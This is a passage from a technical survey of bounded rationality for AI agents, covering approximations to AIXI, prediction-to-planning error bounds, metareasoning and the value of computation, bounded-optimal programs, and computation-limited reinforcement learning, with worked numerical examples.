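Another experiment used a 7 × 7 grid with one-way barriers, where an agent could settle into collecting small rewards and neglect a larger one. The rule earned an average of 0.358 per step, against 0.306 for the best of three settings of R-learning, a standard method for average reward. It learned more slowly at first and overtook R-learning only after about 125,000 steps. Ten runs on one grid show little more than that the method can work on a small MDP.

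Ortega and Braun prove that, for a finite list of environments, the rule converges to the right expert's behaviour under two conditions. One is *consistency*, which requires that if two environments look the same for as long as the right expert is in charge, their experts end up choosing the same actions. Otherwise, the agent could keep switching between the two experts without ever seeing evidence against either.

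The other condition, *boundedness*, requires the evidence for the true environment over each alternative to stay within a fixed distance of its average, whichever experts have been acting. Taken literally, this excludes ordinary slot machines, because the random part of the evidence from t noisy pulls grows like √t. Posterior sampling provably works on slot machines, so the condition is stricter than convergence requires.

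Even when the rule converges, it may take a long time. In an example from Ortega and Braun, the agent gets a reward only after taking the same action k times in a row, and doesn't know whether that action is A or B. Any other action takes it back to the start. A Bayes-optimal agent tries A k times and then knows the answer. The rule chooses between A and B with equal probability at every step until it produces a run of k, which takes about 2^k steps. For k = 20, that is about a million steps, compared with 20 for the Bayes-optimal agent. Staying with one expert for several steps would help here, but Ortega and Braun describe a variant in which the required run keeps growing and the rule usually never converges.

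Convergence also does not account for reward already lost. An agent that presses the button from the earlier example and lands in a trap soon learns which environment it is in. From then on it behaves exactly as the right expert would in the same position, which satisfies the theorem, but it earns nothing because no action makes a difference there. The criterion measures only how far the agent's choices diverge from the expert's, so it counts a harmless divergence the same as a fatal one of equal size.

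Ortega and Braun say that their problem differs from the Bayes-optimal one, and that the rule can be seen either as a heuristic for the old ideal or as the solution to a new one. Only the first reading fits this section's view, because on the second they have made the problem tractable by changing the ideal.

### How prediction errors become planning errors

The view also assumes that a better approximation leads to better decisions. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines this assumption for an agent that plans with an approximate predictor. The agent's choices determine which predictions it relies on, and a planner seeks out the futures its model rates highly, including those the model overrates.

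One of Suwandi's examples shows that a predictor with a tiny average error can still badly mislead a planner. An agent chooses between 0 and 1 twenty times, using a predictor trained on random choices. Every sequence of choices gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, except twenty zeros in a row, which gives it with probability ¼. The predictor is right about every other sequence but puts the probability of reward for twenty zeros at ¾. Random choices produce that sequence about once in a million attempts, so the average error in training is less than a millionth of a bit. A planner that uses the predictor will choose twenty zeros, and its expected reward will be ¼ lower than with any other sequence.

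Suwandi's bounds depend on two quantities. One is η, the divergence in bits between the ideal mixture's predictions and the approximate ones over a whole episode, measured under the policy that gathered the training data. The other is κ, which measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the planner's policy makes any situation more likely than the training policy did. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the agent plans exactly with its predictor, the reward it loses compared with the Bayes-optimal policy is at most

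√(2 · ln 2 · κ · η)

where κ has to cover both policies. With η = 0.001 and κ = 10, the loss is at most 0.12. In the sequence example κ is about a million, and the bound guarantees nothing.

If the planner enters some situations that never occurred in training, κ is infinite. Suwandi gives a second bound for that case, which adds the probability of reaching a poorly covered situation to a similar square-root term. Both terms are necessary. A predictor that is perfect on its training data can still lead the agent to choose a worse action. If the training policy always took a safe action that earns a reward half the time, the predictor may rate an untried action at 0.1 when it earns the reward with probability 0.9. The agent then stays with the safe action and loses 0.4 in expected reward.

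Rare environments raise the prediction error further. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment, the squared prediction error summed over an episode can be of the order of

K + κ · η · 2^K

up to a ceiling set by the length of the episode. With η = 0.001, κ = 10 and K = 20, the first term is 20 and the second is about 10,000. The predictor can make all its mistakes after an opening that is almost unheard of in training but certain in this environment. Those mistakes add almost nothing to the average.

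Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments reach this order of error. Computable predictors can do nearly as much damage as incomputable ones, because a finite table of fractions is computable and can stay close enough to the bad predictor up to the horizon to have nearly the same errors. The result uses a different table for each environment and horizon, puts no bound on the table's size, and applies only to normalized predictors over a finite horizon, so it doesn't cover AIXI's full class. Suwandi leaves open whether a limit on running time or memory would reduce the penalty.

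A good approximation must therefore be accurate in the situations that plans based on it will lead to. A small average error doesn't guarantee this, and the distance between two predictors on training data doesn't measure it.

### Choosing an approximation for a budget

The main objection to the view is that a designer can't choose an approximation from the ideal alone. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that AIXI's ideal policy maximizes expected reward without taking the agent's computation into account. Suppose that, after n simulations, one method falls short of the best reward by 100/n and another by 1/√n. Both converge to the ideal. With 400 simulations, the shortfalls are 0.25 and 0.05, so the second method is better. With a million, they are 0.0001 and 0.001, so the first is better. The choice therefore depends on how many simulations the agent can run, which the ideal leaves out.

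A defender can answer with anytime algorithms, which don't need a budget fixed beforehand. The agent acts on the best answer it has when time runs out. Tree search already works this way, and there is an anytime algorithm for approximating AIXI to within a small tolerance.

This answers part of the objection. If the deadline is unknown, thinking does no harm before it arrives, and the designer has only one algorithm, then running it until the deadline is sensible. But if every second of thought reduces the agent's payoff, the agent has to decide when to stop, which requires estimating how much another second would improve its plan. The reply also doesn't help a designer choose between two algorithms, since both methods in the example are anytime algorithms.

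Convergence to the ideal is also a very weak reason to choose an algorithm. An algorithm that acts at random for its first 10³⁰ steps and perfectly afterwards converges, but it is useless. To rule it out, a designer has to know how good an algorithm's answers are after a second or an hour. Researchers find this out by running the candidates on sample problems. This ranks algorithms by what they achieve with limited computation, which is a different standard from closeness to an agent with unlimited computation.

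Genewein and colleagues themselves supply some of the best evidence for the objection. They observe that simply giving brute-force search more computation fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, and that the gains have come from more efficient search, through better priors, heuristics and learned value estimates. A theory of the limit can explain what these improvements approximate, but it gives a designer no reason to prefer one heuristic to another on the machine they have.

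## The view that each computation is an action with a value and a cost

An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever the agent needs one, but when every second of thought has a cost, the agent still has to decide when to stop. Another view makes that decision part of the theory by treating each computation as an action. A computation has a cost, and it has value because it may lead the agent to a better choice. The agent runs it if the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and otherwise acts. Researchers call this *metareasoning*, reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop and act.

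*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson applied the economics of buying information to calculation and Good independently proposed using the same idea to control a chess program's search. Horvitz applied it to medical advice. He objected that computer scientists mostly measured how long an algorithm takes to finish, while physicians under pressure need to know how good an answer they can get in the next minute. His model of a diagnosis therefore includes a decision about how to compute, alongside decisions about whether to do more tests and which disease to assume.

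Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general method for choosing computations one at a time. According to Furcy's (1999) summary of a chapter of their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, they claim that the method works for any subject matter because it needs only the expected value of each option and the likely effect of each computation on that value. However, some computations must be worth more than others, and the agent must be able to predict which.

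### What a computation is worth

An agent is choosing between plan A, which is worth 0.6, and plan B, which is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1. B is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent would choose A if it had to decide now. It can first run a computation that reveals B's value, at a cost of 0.05. It would then choose B if B is worth 0.9 and A otherwise, for an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. This is 0.15 more than A is worth, so the computation has a net value of 0.10 after subtracting its cost, and the agent should run it.

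If A were worth 0.95, neither result would change the choice, so the computation would leave the agent 0.05 worse off. The computation would be most valuable if A were worth 0.5, which is B's expected value beforehand. Computing is worthwhile when the options seem close in value and the result could show which is better.

Write s for the results the agent has so far, and s′ for the same results with the outcome of computation c added. If c is the last computation before the agent acts, its net value is

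VOC₁(c, s) = E[ maxₐ E(reward | a, s′) ] − maxₐ E(reward | a, s) − cost(c)

Apart from the cost, this is the same formula that gave all computation zero value for a logically omniscient agent. It gives a useful answer here because the agent does not know the result of the calculation in advance and assigns a probability to each possible result, as it would for an experiment. The agent needs a source for these probabilities, and notes on Russell and Wefald's work at CogSci Summaries mention collecting them as statistics. For example, a chess program could record how often a deeper search overturned its first choice of move. If these statistics are a poor guide to the current position, the program will analyze the wrong moves.

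### The metalevel decision process

Most computations are not the last one, so the agent has to plan a sequence of them. Hay and colleagues describe this as an MDP in its own right, the *metalevel decision process*. A state is the list of results so far. In every state the agent can run one of the available computations or stop. A computation earns a reward of minus its cost and adds its result to the list. Stopping ends the process and earns the expected reward of whichever real action now looks best. The value of a state is therefore

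V(s) = max { maxₐ E(reward | a, s), max over c of [ E(V(s′)) − cost(c) ] }

and the full *value of computation* puts V(s′) where the one-step formula had the value of acting at once:

VOC(c, s) = E(V(s′)) − maxₐ E(reward | a, s) − cost(c)

It counts everything the agent might usefully compute afterwards. The agent should stop exactly when no computation has a positive value.

Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's expected number of computations in this process is at most the value of perfect information (what the agent would gain by knowing the true worth of every action) divided by the cost of one computation. The actual number may have no limit, however. Suppose an agent must choose between an action that succeeds with probability 1/2 and one whose success probability is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, and each simulation of the uncertain action costs 0.005. The best policy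 is to simulate until successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, against a bound of about 17. But each pair of simulations cancels out with probability 4/9 (Hay and colleagues give 1/3), which leaves the agent where it began. About twice in a million decisions, the simulations will cost the agent more in total than the 1/6 it could gain by choosing the better action. Continuing is still optimal then, because the agent cannot recover the cost of past simulations.

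A shortcut like the Gittins index can't always pick the best computation, because it scores each option only on that option's own record, and the best choice can depend on the other options. In an example from Hay and colleagues, a wide option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, a narrow option is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third option has a known value. The agent can learn the value of the wide or narrow option at a cost of 0.2. If the third option is worth 0, the agent should look at the wide option, for an expected net gain of 0.05. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should look at the narrow option instead, for an expected net gain of 0.20.

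### Why one-step lookahead stops too early

An agent that cannot solve the metalevel process can evaluate every computation as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald call this the *single-step assumption* in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*.

Looking only one computation ahead fails even on a small problem. Plan A is worth 0.8. Plan B is worth the average of two unknown parts, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can check either part, and each check subtracts 0.02 from its payoff. One check moves B's expected value from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25. Both are below 0.8, so one check alone cannot change the choice, and its one-step value is −0.02. But if the first part turns out to be 1, the agent can check the other part and learn whether B is worth 1 or 0.5, which improves the choice by 0.1 on average.

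| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Net gain over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A at once | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Check one part | 0.80 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Check both parts | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Check the second part only if the first is 1 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The best policy begins with a check, but an agent that looks one step ahead takes A immediately.

Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule may stop too early but never computes when the optimal policy would stop. If the rule would stop now and in every state the agent could still reach, then stopping is optimal. The two-part plan does not meet this condition, because the rule would call for a second check after a first result of 1.

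An agent that looks further ahead still fails in this way on problems that need more checks. If B is the average of ten such parts and A is worth 0.97, nine checks that all return 1 raise B only to 0.95. So an agent that looks nine steps ahead never starts checking, however little computation each check takes.

A better remedy is to restrict which computations the agent considers instead of how many steps it looks ahead. The *blinkered policy* of Hay and colleagues allows any number of computations but assumes they will all concern the same action. It solves the two-part plan correctly because both parts belong to B. In simulated choices among 25 options, it did significantly better than all the other rules tested, while the one-step rule soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice. The blinkered policy requires each computation to inform only one action, so it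 does not apply if plans share parts.

The one-step rule can be good enough in practice, although Russell and Wefald concede that the single-step assumption is untenable in general. Their Othello program used the rule to choose each step of its search and soundly beat a program using alpha-beta, a standard method of game search. Both programs judged positions with the same evaluation function, but Russell and Wefald's examined significantly fewer positions.

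### Tree search as a choice of computations

Monte Carlo tree search has to choose thousands of simulations per decision, and each simulation is a computation. The usual method, UCT, chooses them by the average-plus-bonus rule described earlier, which comes from the theory of slot machines. Hay and colleagues argue that this theory does not fit, because a gambler who pulls a bad machine loses money, while simulating a bad move only takes time, and no more than simulating a good one. UCT therefore avoids moves with low estimates more than it should. It also has no rule for when to stop simulating, because the theory assumes that the gambler never stops.

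They replaced UCT's rule for choosing the first move of each simulation with an estimate of the value of information, and left the rest of the search unchanged. On a 9 × 9 Go board, the modified program won 64 per cent of its games against the original when each had 10,000 simulations per move. The modified program stopped early when more simulations seemed pointless, and saved the unused ones for later moves. Its advantage was smaller with far fewer or far more simulations. The original program was a strong player, but not the most advanced engine in its Go package.

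Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, extend the calculation to later moves. In their example, one room has two boxes and another has five. Each box holds an unknown sum of money drawn from the same distribution. You choose a room and then take one box. If you must pick the box blindly, the rooms are equally good. If you can look inside every box in the room first, the room with five is better, because you can take the best of five rather than the best of two.

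The *static value* of an action is its expected value if the agent does no more computing afterward. The *dynamic value* is its expected value if the agent resolves all its remaining uncertainty before its later choices. If each sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, both rooms have a static value of 0.5, while their dynamic values are 0.67 and 0.83. Sezener and Dayan prove that the expected value with any fixed set of further computations lies between the static and dynamic values. With one look, for example, either room is worth 0.625.

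A search can use either value to pick the computation that most increases the expected value of the best first move. This also corrects a fault in earlier rules, which valued a computation only if it might change the first move. Under those rules, looking in a box had no value if you would stay in the same room whatever you found, even though looking is still useful.

One-step lookahead still fails with dynamic values, because they account for computations after the first real action, and the two-part plan needs two computations before it. B offers no later choices, so its static and dynamic values are both 0.5, and after one good check both are 0.75. A rule that picks computations one at a time by either value therefore assigns no benefit to the first check. Sezener and Dayan prove that their rules eventually find the best action, but the proof assumes that the agent repeats every computation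 without limit. That assumption is reasonable for the bell-shaped beliefs in their experiments, where any result has some chance of changing the choice, but not for parts that can only be 0 or 1.

In their experiments, the static rule matched or beat every other method on random trees with 128 possible endings and at most 128 simulations. On a small version of peg solitaire, it did best with few simulations. With many simulations, the dynamic rule matched a method based on Thompson sampling and beat the others. This fits the theory, since an agent that will do little more thinking should value its options as they stand.

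*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) describes a wider class of algorithms as metalevel decision processes, including every procedure whose internal steps matter only through the final answer and the resources they use. In this framework, UCT approximates the one-step value of computation. It considers how a simulation affects the choice at the current node of the search tree instead of the choice the agent actually faces, and it replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic upper bound. These shortcuts make UCT fast, but they ignore how much the agent's real options differ in value.

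Tuisov derives *weighted A\**, a route-finding method, in the same way. It extends the partial route with the lowest g + w·h, where g is the distance covered, h is an estimate of the distance left and w is a fixed weight. Suppose one partial route has 40 km covered and 50 km left in a straight line, and a second has 70 km covered and 25 km left. With w = 1 the scores are 90 and 95, so the search extends the first. If roads are typically 1.3 times as long as straight lines, w should be 1.3, and the scores become 105 and 102.5, so the search extends the second. Tuisov proves that extending the route with the lowest score has the highest one-step value if the agent already has a complete route, extending a partial route reveals the best way to finish it, all extensions cost the same, and the errors in g + w·h follow the same distribution for every partial route. Real searches violate the second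 of these conditions at almost every step, because extending a route by one junction reveals only the next few roads, not the best way to finish.

More practically, Tuisov proves that choosing the most informative computation, as is commonly advised, can be worse than choosing the most valuable one by any factor. Suppose an agent must guess two yes-or-no facts. The first is true with probability 0.5, and a wrong guess incurs a loss of 0.01. The second is true with probability 0.1, and a wrong guess incurs a loss of 1. Revealing the first provides one bit of information but reduces the expected loss by only 0.005. Revealing the second provides 0.47 bits and reduces the expected loss by 0.1, twenty times as much. However, if losses lie between 0 and 1 and the agent acts straight after a computation that provides I units of information (measured with natural logarithms), the computation can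 reduce the expected loss by at most √(I/2). Low information can therefore justify skipping a computation, even though high information doesn't justify running one. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not show whether these derivations lead to better searches.

### Thinking in an unknown environment

In the work described so far, the agent knows how its environment behaves and is uncertain only because it has not finished calculating. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) adds unknown dynamics. Its *meta-BAMDP* is a Bayes-adaptive MDP in which the agent also chooses its computations. Each state consists of the environment's state, the agent's beliefs about the environment, and the part of the plan it has worked out so far. A real action changes the first two, while a computation changes only the plan. When the agent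 acts, it must take the action that has the highest value under its current plan.

In the two-pull slot-machine problem from earlier, an agent that does no computation beyond comparing averages pulls the known machine twice. With one computation, the agent can work out what it would do after a win or a loss on the unknown machine, and find that trying that machine first is worth about 0.008 more. It should run the computation if the cost is less than that. To explore, this agent has to do the computation as well as give up some immediate reward, so it explores less as the cost of computation rises.

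Godara and Alemán prove two theorems about slot machines that make the problem smaller. First, an optimal agent computes only if the result will change its next action. Any other computation can wait, since after acting the agent will know more about which futures still matter. Second, working out more of the plan never lowers the estimated value of an option, because it can only reveal further chances to switch. The agent can therefore stop computing once its estimate for its favourite option is at least as high as its estimates for the others could ever become.

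These theorems help only a little. With two machines, they extended exhaustive calculation from tasks of two pulls to tasks of six. For longer tasks, Godara and Alemán limited how much the agent could plan at once. Their results stayed the same when they relaxed the limit from one computation to several, which suggests that shallow metareasoning is nearly optimal in this task. However, they could compare the approximations only with one another, because nobody could compute the exact answer.

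Godara and Alemán's model also simplifies the problem by giving each computation a cost but no duration, so the agent never has to divide its time between observing and planning. The test for when to stop uses the exact values of the alternatives, which the agent could know only by solving the original Bayes-adaptive problem. They accept this because they want to explain how people explore, not to build a faster planner, but it means an agent could not use the same calculation to reduce its own computation.

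### The regress

This is an instance of the regress described earlier, because deciding how to compute also takes computation, and so does deciding how to decide. In the two-part plan, the best policy gains 0.02 over choosing A at once, which equals the cost of a single check. If working out that policy costs more than 0.02, the agent would have done better to choose A at once.

This view no longer assumes that the agent knows the results of its ordinary calculations in advance, but it still assumes logical omniscience at the metalevel. The definition of the value of computation uses V, the solution of the metalevel process, as though the agent knew V without computing it.

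Solving the metalevel process exactly can be much harder than answering the original question. Suppose B is an average of 20 parts with different weights, and each part is either 0 or 1. An agent can find B's value without metareasoning by checking all 20 parts. In the metalevel process, each part can be unchecked, 0 or 1, so exact backward induction has to evaluate 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, states. Sezener (2018) concludes in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* that an agent can choose computations perfectly at one level only by doing a great deal of computation one level up. If the ordinary reasoner is good enough, perfect metareasoning will probably do worse than none, because it uses more computation to reach the same answer.

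Godara and Alemán overstate the objection when they describe the metalevel problem as always at least as hard as the original. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every computation has a cost greater than 1, the best metalevel policy is to stop immediately, however hard the original problem is. Sezener adds that *some* metareasoning can beat both extremes, and compares it to training a neural network, where many rough steps often achieve more than a few exact ones. Defending the view therefore depends on finding metareasoning whose benefit exceeds its cost.

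One way to end the regress is to give the agent a quick rule for choosing computations and never have it question the rule. Russell and Wefald's Othello program and the modified Go program both did this. The rule is worth using only if its better choices make up for the time it takes. If choosing a simulation takes half as long as running it, the agent completes only two-thirds as many simulations in the same time. The published results are weaker evidence of a net benefit than they seem, because the Go matches and Sezener and Dayan's experiments gave every method the same number of simulations and didn't count the time spent choosing them. Sezener and Dayan say that their rules may be worthwhile only when simulations take a lot of compute. A fixed rule is a good answer to the regress for such problems, but it isn't guaranteed to suit the problem, as the two-part plan shows.

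A designer can instead have the agent learn the rule in advance. *Learning to select computations* (2017) starts from the metalevel decision process. The solution to this process is a policy for choosing computations, which an agent can learn from practice as it would learn to play a game. The cost of learning is then spread over all later decisions. If practice has a cost of 10 and raises the value of each decision by 0.02, the total gain equals the cost after 500 decisions. Hay and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they set their Go program's stopping threshold by playing trial games.

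The saving depends on the later problems resembling the practice problems. An agent that has learned to check the second part whenever the first is 1 gains 0.02 when A is worth 0.8, but loses nearly 0.03 when A is worth 0.99. Someone also has to decide how long the agent should practise, and any theory of that decision faces the same regress. The regress matters less here, because a designer can spend a month on a choice that the agent would have to make in a second. But a designer who chooses the agent's rule for computing might as well choose its whole program the same way, which is the approach of bounded optimality.

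The most satisfying reply would be a proof that one level of metareasoning captures nearly all the available gain. Hay and colleagues come close to this in one case, where an agent chooses between an action with a known probability of success and one whose probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each simulation of the uncertain action costs c. They prove that an optimal agent runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 when c = 0.001. Since only the numbers of successes and failures matter, a table of about 31,000 entries holds the whole optimal policy. A laptop can fill in the table almost instantly, and the agent can reuse it for every decision of the same kind. A second level of metareasoning could add nothing here, because the first is already optimal and takes very little computation.

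With several uncertain actions, the blinkered policy can reuse such tables, but nobody has proved how close it comes to the optimum. Metareasoning, at any number of levels, can never gain more than the value of perfect information. This bound is 0.05 for the two-part plan, so an agent about to spend 0.06 on deciding how to think should choose A immediately. In large problems the bound may be far above what the agent could gain, and Sezener and Dayan point out that the expected maximum it depends on is generally hard to compute. Shallow metareasoning cannot be proved sufficient in general, because for any fixed number of steps there is a version of the ten-part plan that needs one more.

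## The view that computation limits which programs an agent can run

A designer can choose an agent's whole program instead of working out how the agent should choose each computation. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), look for the program that earns the most reward among those a given machine can run. They call such a program *bounded-optimal*, a term Horvitz had used in 1987.

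### Programs and the policies they produce

A policy specifies what an agent does at every step, but not how the agent computes it. The agent's machine runs a program to produce those actions. At each step, the machine receives an observation, carries out a limited number of instructions, updates its memory and outputs an action. If the program hasn't reached a decision by then, the agent does nothing or repeats its last action, so the resulting policy includes every delay.

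A chess program that searches the whole game tree would eventually find the best move, but in a tournament the policy it produces is to make no move and lose on time. Russell and Subramanian call a policy *feasible* for a machine if some program on that machine produces it. This is much stricter than being computable, because the program has to produce the right action at the right time.

Let L(M) be the set of programs that machine M can run, p(E) the probability of environment E, and U(l, M, E) the reward that program l earns when it runs on M in that environment. The bounded-optimal program is

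l* = argmax over l in L(M) of Σ_E p(E) · U(l, M, E)

The Bayes-optimal policy maximizes the same average over all policies, feasible or not. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 10^(20 million) different programs. That number is finite, so at least one program is the best, and the machine can run it by definition. (The formula treats the machine as separate from the environment, an assumption that Orseau and Ring drop in their embedded version.)

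In the earlier example of two machines, each could act at once for 0.7 or spend ten steps finding a plan worth 1.0. If that were the only problem they faced, the bounded-optimal program for both would contain the better plan. Thinking has value only because an agent meets more situations than it can store answers for. Suppose there are a million such problems, all equally likely, and each machine has room for 200,000 stored plans. Both machines should use a stored plan when they have one. Otherwise, the slow machine should act at once and the fast one should think, which gives them overall averages of 0.76 and 0.96.

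A bounded-optimal program can therefore make some decisions worse than another program on the same machine would. When the slow machine meets a problem it has no stored plan for, it earns 0.7. A program that stored a plan for that problem would have earned 1.0, but it would have had to leave out another plan. The formula uses the program's average score, so no single decision has to be the best possible. As with Icard's way of scoring programs, the agent also avoids the regress.

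### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian find the bounded-optimal program for a simple letter-sorting machine. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable time, and the machine must then sort the current letter using the best reading it has, or reject the letter if it has no reading. A program is a list of recognisers to run in order, each of which takes a known time and is right with a known probability.

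If the time of the next arrival were known, the best program would be the most accurate recogniser that finishes in time. If there were instead a fixed penalty per second, the best program would be the recogniser with the highest accuracy minus total time penalty. A list of several recognisers can be better than a single recogniser only when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose three recognisers take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are right with probability 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and a rejected letter is worth nothing.

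| Program | Chance of sorting the letter correctly |
|---|---|
| 2-second recogniser | 0.24 |
| 5-second recogniser | 0.25 |
| 7-second recogniser | 0.21 |
| 2-second, then 7-second | 0.28 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.30 |

The last program produces a reading worth 0.3 after 2 seconds and a better one worth 0.5 after 7 seconds. The next letter arrives between those times with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so the program's value is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30.

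There is always a best program that runs its recognisers in increasing order of both accuracy and running time. With 40 recognisers, about a trillion lists still fit this order. Russell and Subramanian prove that filling in a table like the one for the Bellman recursion finds the best list. For each recogniser and each finishing time, the table records the value of the best list that ends with that recogniser at that time. If the recognisers take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, filling in the table takes roughly 1.3 million operations.

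They tested the method in a simulation with 40 such recognisers, assuming that a recogniser that takes t seconds has an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t). The machine did best at about six letters a minute, where the optimal list achieved about 7 per cent more utility than the best single recogniser on the same hardware. When arrival times became more variable, the single recogniser did worse but the optimal list was hardly affected. The list does better because it already has a quick reading when the next letter arrives early.

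The proof covers only lists of ready-made recognisers. A program of another kind might do better, for example one in which the second recogniser reuses the work of the first.

### The best up to a constant factor

Strict bounded optimality is a fragile property. A slightly faster machine or a small saving in one subroutine can change which program is the best. Complexity theorists avoid this problem by ignoring constant factors in running time, and Russell and Subramanian do the same. Write V(l, M, n) for the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and kM for a machine k times as fast. The program l is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

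V(l, kM, n) ≥ V(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n above n₀

To match any rival in the worst case, l needs only a machine k times as fast. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time, because taking more time can itself lower the reward.

With this allowance, a single program can handle any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose a program designed for the actual deadline produces its answer after 5 seconds. The 8-second program is at least as good, and running the programs for 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds takes 15 seconds. A machine four times as fast finishes them in 3.75 seconds. A factor of four is always enough, because the first run long enough to match the specially designed program takes less than twice that program's time, and that run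 and all the earlier ones together take less than twice as long as that run alone. If each second of delay instead lowers the agent's utility, the single program also needs a threshold for how good an answer must be before it stops.

This lets a designer combine parts built separately. Suppose one part of the sorter finds the address on the envelope and another reads it. The best version of each part depends on how much time the other leaves it, so changing either may mean redesigning both. If each part does well in whatever time it gets, the designer can build each one once and then decide how to divide the time. Russell and Subramanian cite a result by Zilberstein and Russell that this division can be computed in time proportional to the number of parts, provided the parts form a tree with limited branching. If the total time is unknown, the designer can run the combined system repeatedly,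 doubling the deadline each time. The system is guaranteed to do well only relative to other ways of combining the same parts.

The constant factor hides differences that may matter to an actual agent. Suppose the slow machine has no stored plans and must either act at once, which scores 0.7, or think first, which scores 0.5. On a machine twice as fast, thinking first would score 0.75. Thinking first therefore passes the test with k = 2, even though acting at once is better on the machine the agent has.

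### Policies with a time limit

The mail sorter shows how to use a fixed amount of computation well. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) consider how much an agent can lose by having too little. They describe each state as a string of n bits and give the agent two possible actions. A policy is *t-bounded* if a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer that works on a tape of symbols) can choose the action in at most t(n) steps. They also assume every program is shorter than some fixed length, since real agents have limited memory.

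The *policy hierarchy theorem* compares a time limit t(n) with a limit g(n) that grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n), such as t(n) = n³ and g(n) = n². By the theorem, there is an MDP in which some policy with a time limit proportional to t(n) is optimal, while every policy limited to g(n) falls short by an arbitrarily large amount.

The proof uses the *time hierarchy theorem*, a classical result that computers with more time can answer more yes-or-no questions:

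1. Each state contains the text of a program, followed by padding.
2. The right action is the opposite of what that program would choose if it were given the same state.
3. A policy with the larger time limit can simulate the program and reverse its choice.
4. A g-bounded policy comes from a program too, so some states contain its own text. In those states, the right action is by definition the one it doesn't take.

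Simulating a program takes longer than running it, so the two limits must differ by more than a logarithmic factor, and the padding must be long enough. Each episode lasts one step, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for the right action and −R for the wrong one.

Unlike the PSPACE result, this theorem doesn't rest on an unproved assumption about complexity classes. The agent also sees the whole state and plans only one step, so the only difficulty is working out what to do in that state. The gap is large only because the designer can make R as large as they like. If programs can be up to 1,000 bits long, the proof guarantees a mistake in only about one episode in 2 × 10³⁰¹. The theorem therefore proves that limited computation can greatly reduce an agent's performance, but not that it does so in ordinary tasks.

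Ghugare and colleagues add that familiar results about MDPs may not hold when computation is limited. For example, an optimal policy for an MDP needs only the current state, but a chess program with little time can play better by keeping its analysis from the previous move.

The other theorem shows how an agent with too little computation can score perfectly in training and still fail later. It uses a version of the same puzzle with many steps. Each right action removes one symbol of padding, so tasks with more padding have longer horizons. The agent gets a reward when the padding is gone, but a wrong action ends the episode with no reward. If the training tasks are few and short enough, a g-bounded policy can store all the right actions and get a perfect score. On infinitely many longer tasks, however, the policy reaches a state that contains its own text, chooses the wrong action and gets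 no reward.

A policy with the larger limit can solve tasks of every length, but the theorem doesn't show that training will find it. An agent with more time can also run policies that merely store the training answers, and these score just as well in training.

### More computation with the same parameters

In an ordinary neural network, more computation usually requires more *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. To separate the two, Ghugare and colleagues built a network that passes its input through the same block N times. On each pass, the block mixes the contents of its memory c with a newly calculated result I:

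new c = f · c + (1 − f) · I

The network calculates f, which lies between 0 and 1, separately for each entry in memory. Increasing N adds computation without adding parameters.

They tested the network on 31 tasks, with five random seeds per experiment. In four of the tasks, the agent carries boxes to targets on a 6 × 6 grid. In another two, it presses switches that also flip their neighbours until the lights match a target pattern. The other 25 are simulated navigation and manipulation tasks that the agent has to learn from a fixed data set.

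On the harder box and manipulation tasks, increasing N from one to ten raised performance by up to ten times. On the box and lights tasks, performance often peaked at five passes, and navigation improved only slightly. On these six tasks, they also compared ten passes with two other designs. A plain network had about as many parameters as the recurrent one but did less computation. A residual network, which has separate parameters for every layer, used about twice as much computation and, by their count, about five times as many parameters. (On the box tasks it had 3 million parameters against 500,000, which is six times as many.) The success rates on the training tasks at the end of training were:

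| Task | Recurrent, ten passes | Residual | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four boxes, to a neighbouring quadrant | 99.6% | 98.8% | 34.1% |
| Three boxes, to a neighbouring quadrant | 99.7% | 99.7% | 60.5% |
| Four boxes, one out of place | 95.0% | 90.6% | 73.2% |
| Four boxes, two out of place | 98.9% | 82.5% | 64.3% |
| Lights, 3 × 3 | 100.0% | 84.2% | 0.5% |
| Lights, 4 × 5 | 72.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

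They then tested the networks on longer tasks than any in training, such as putting four boxes in place after training with only one out of place. The recurrent network beat the plain network on every task, and it beat the residual network on four.

The results in the table depend on the form of the computation as well as the amount. The residual network did more computation and still failed on the larger lights puzzle. When Ghugare and colleagues replaced the repeated block with a residual one, extra passes helped less. The comparisons in which only N changes are better evidence for the value of computation itself.

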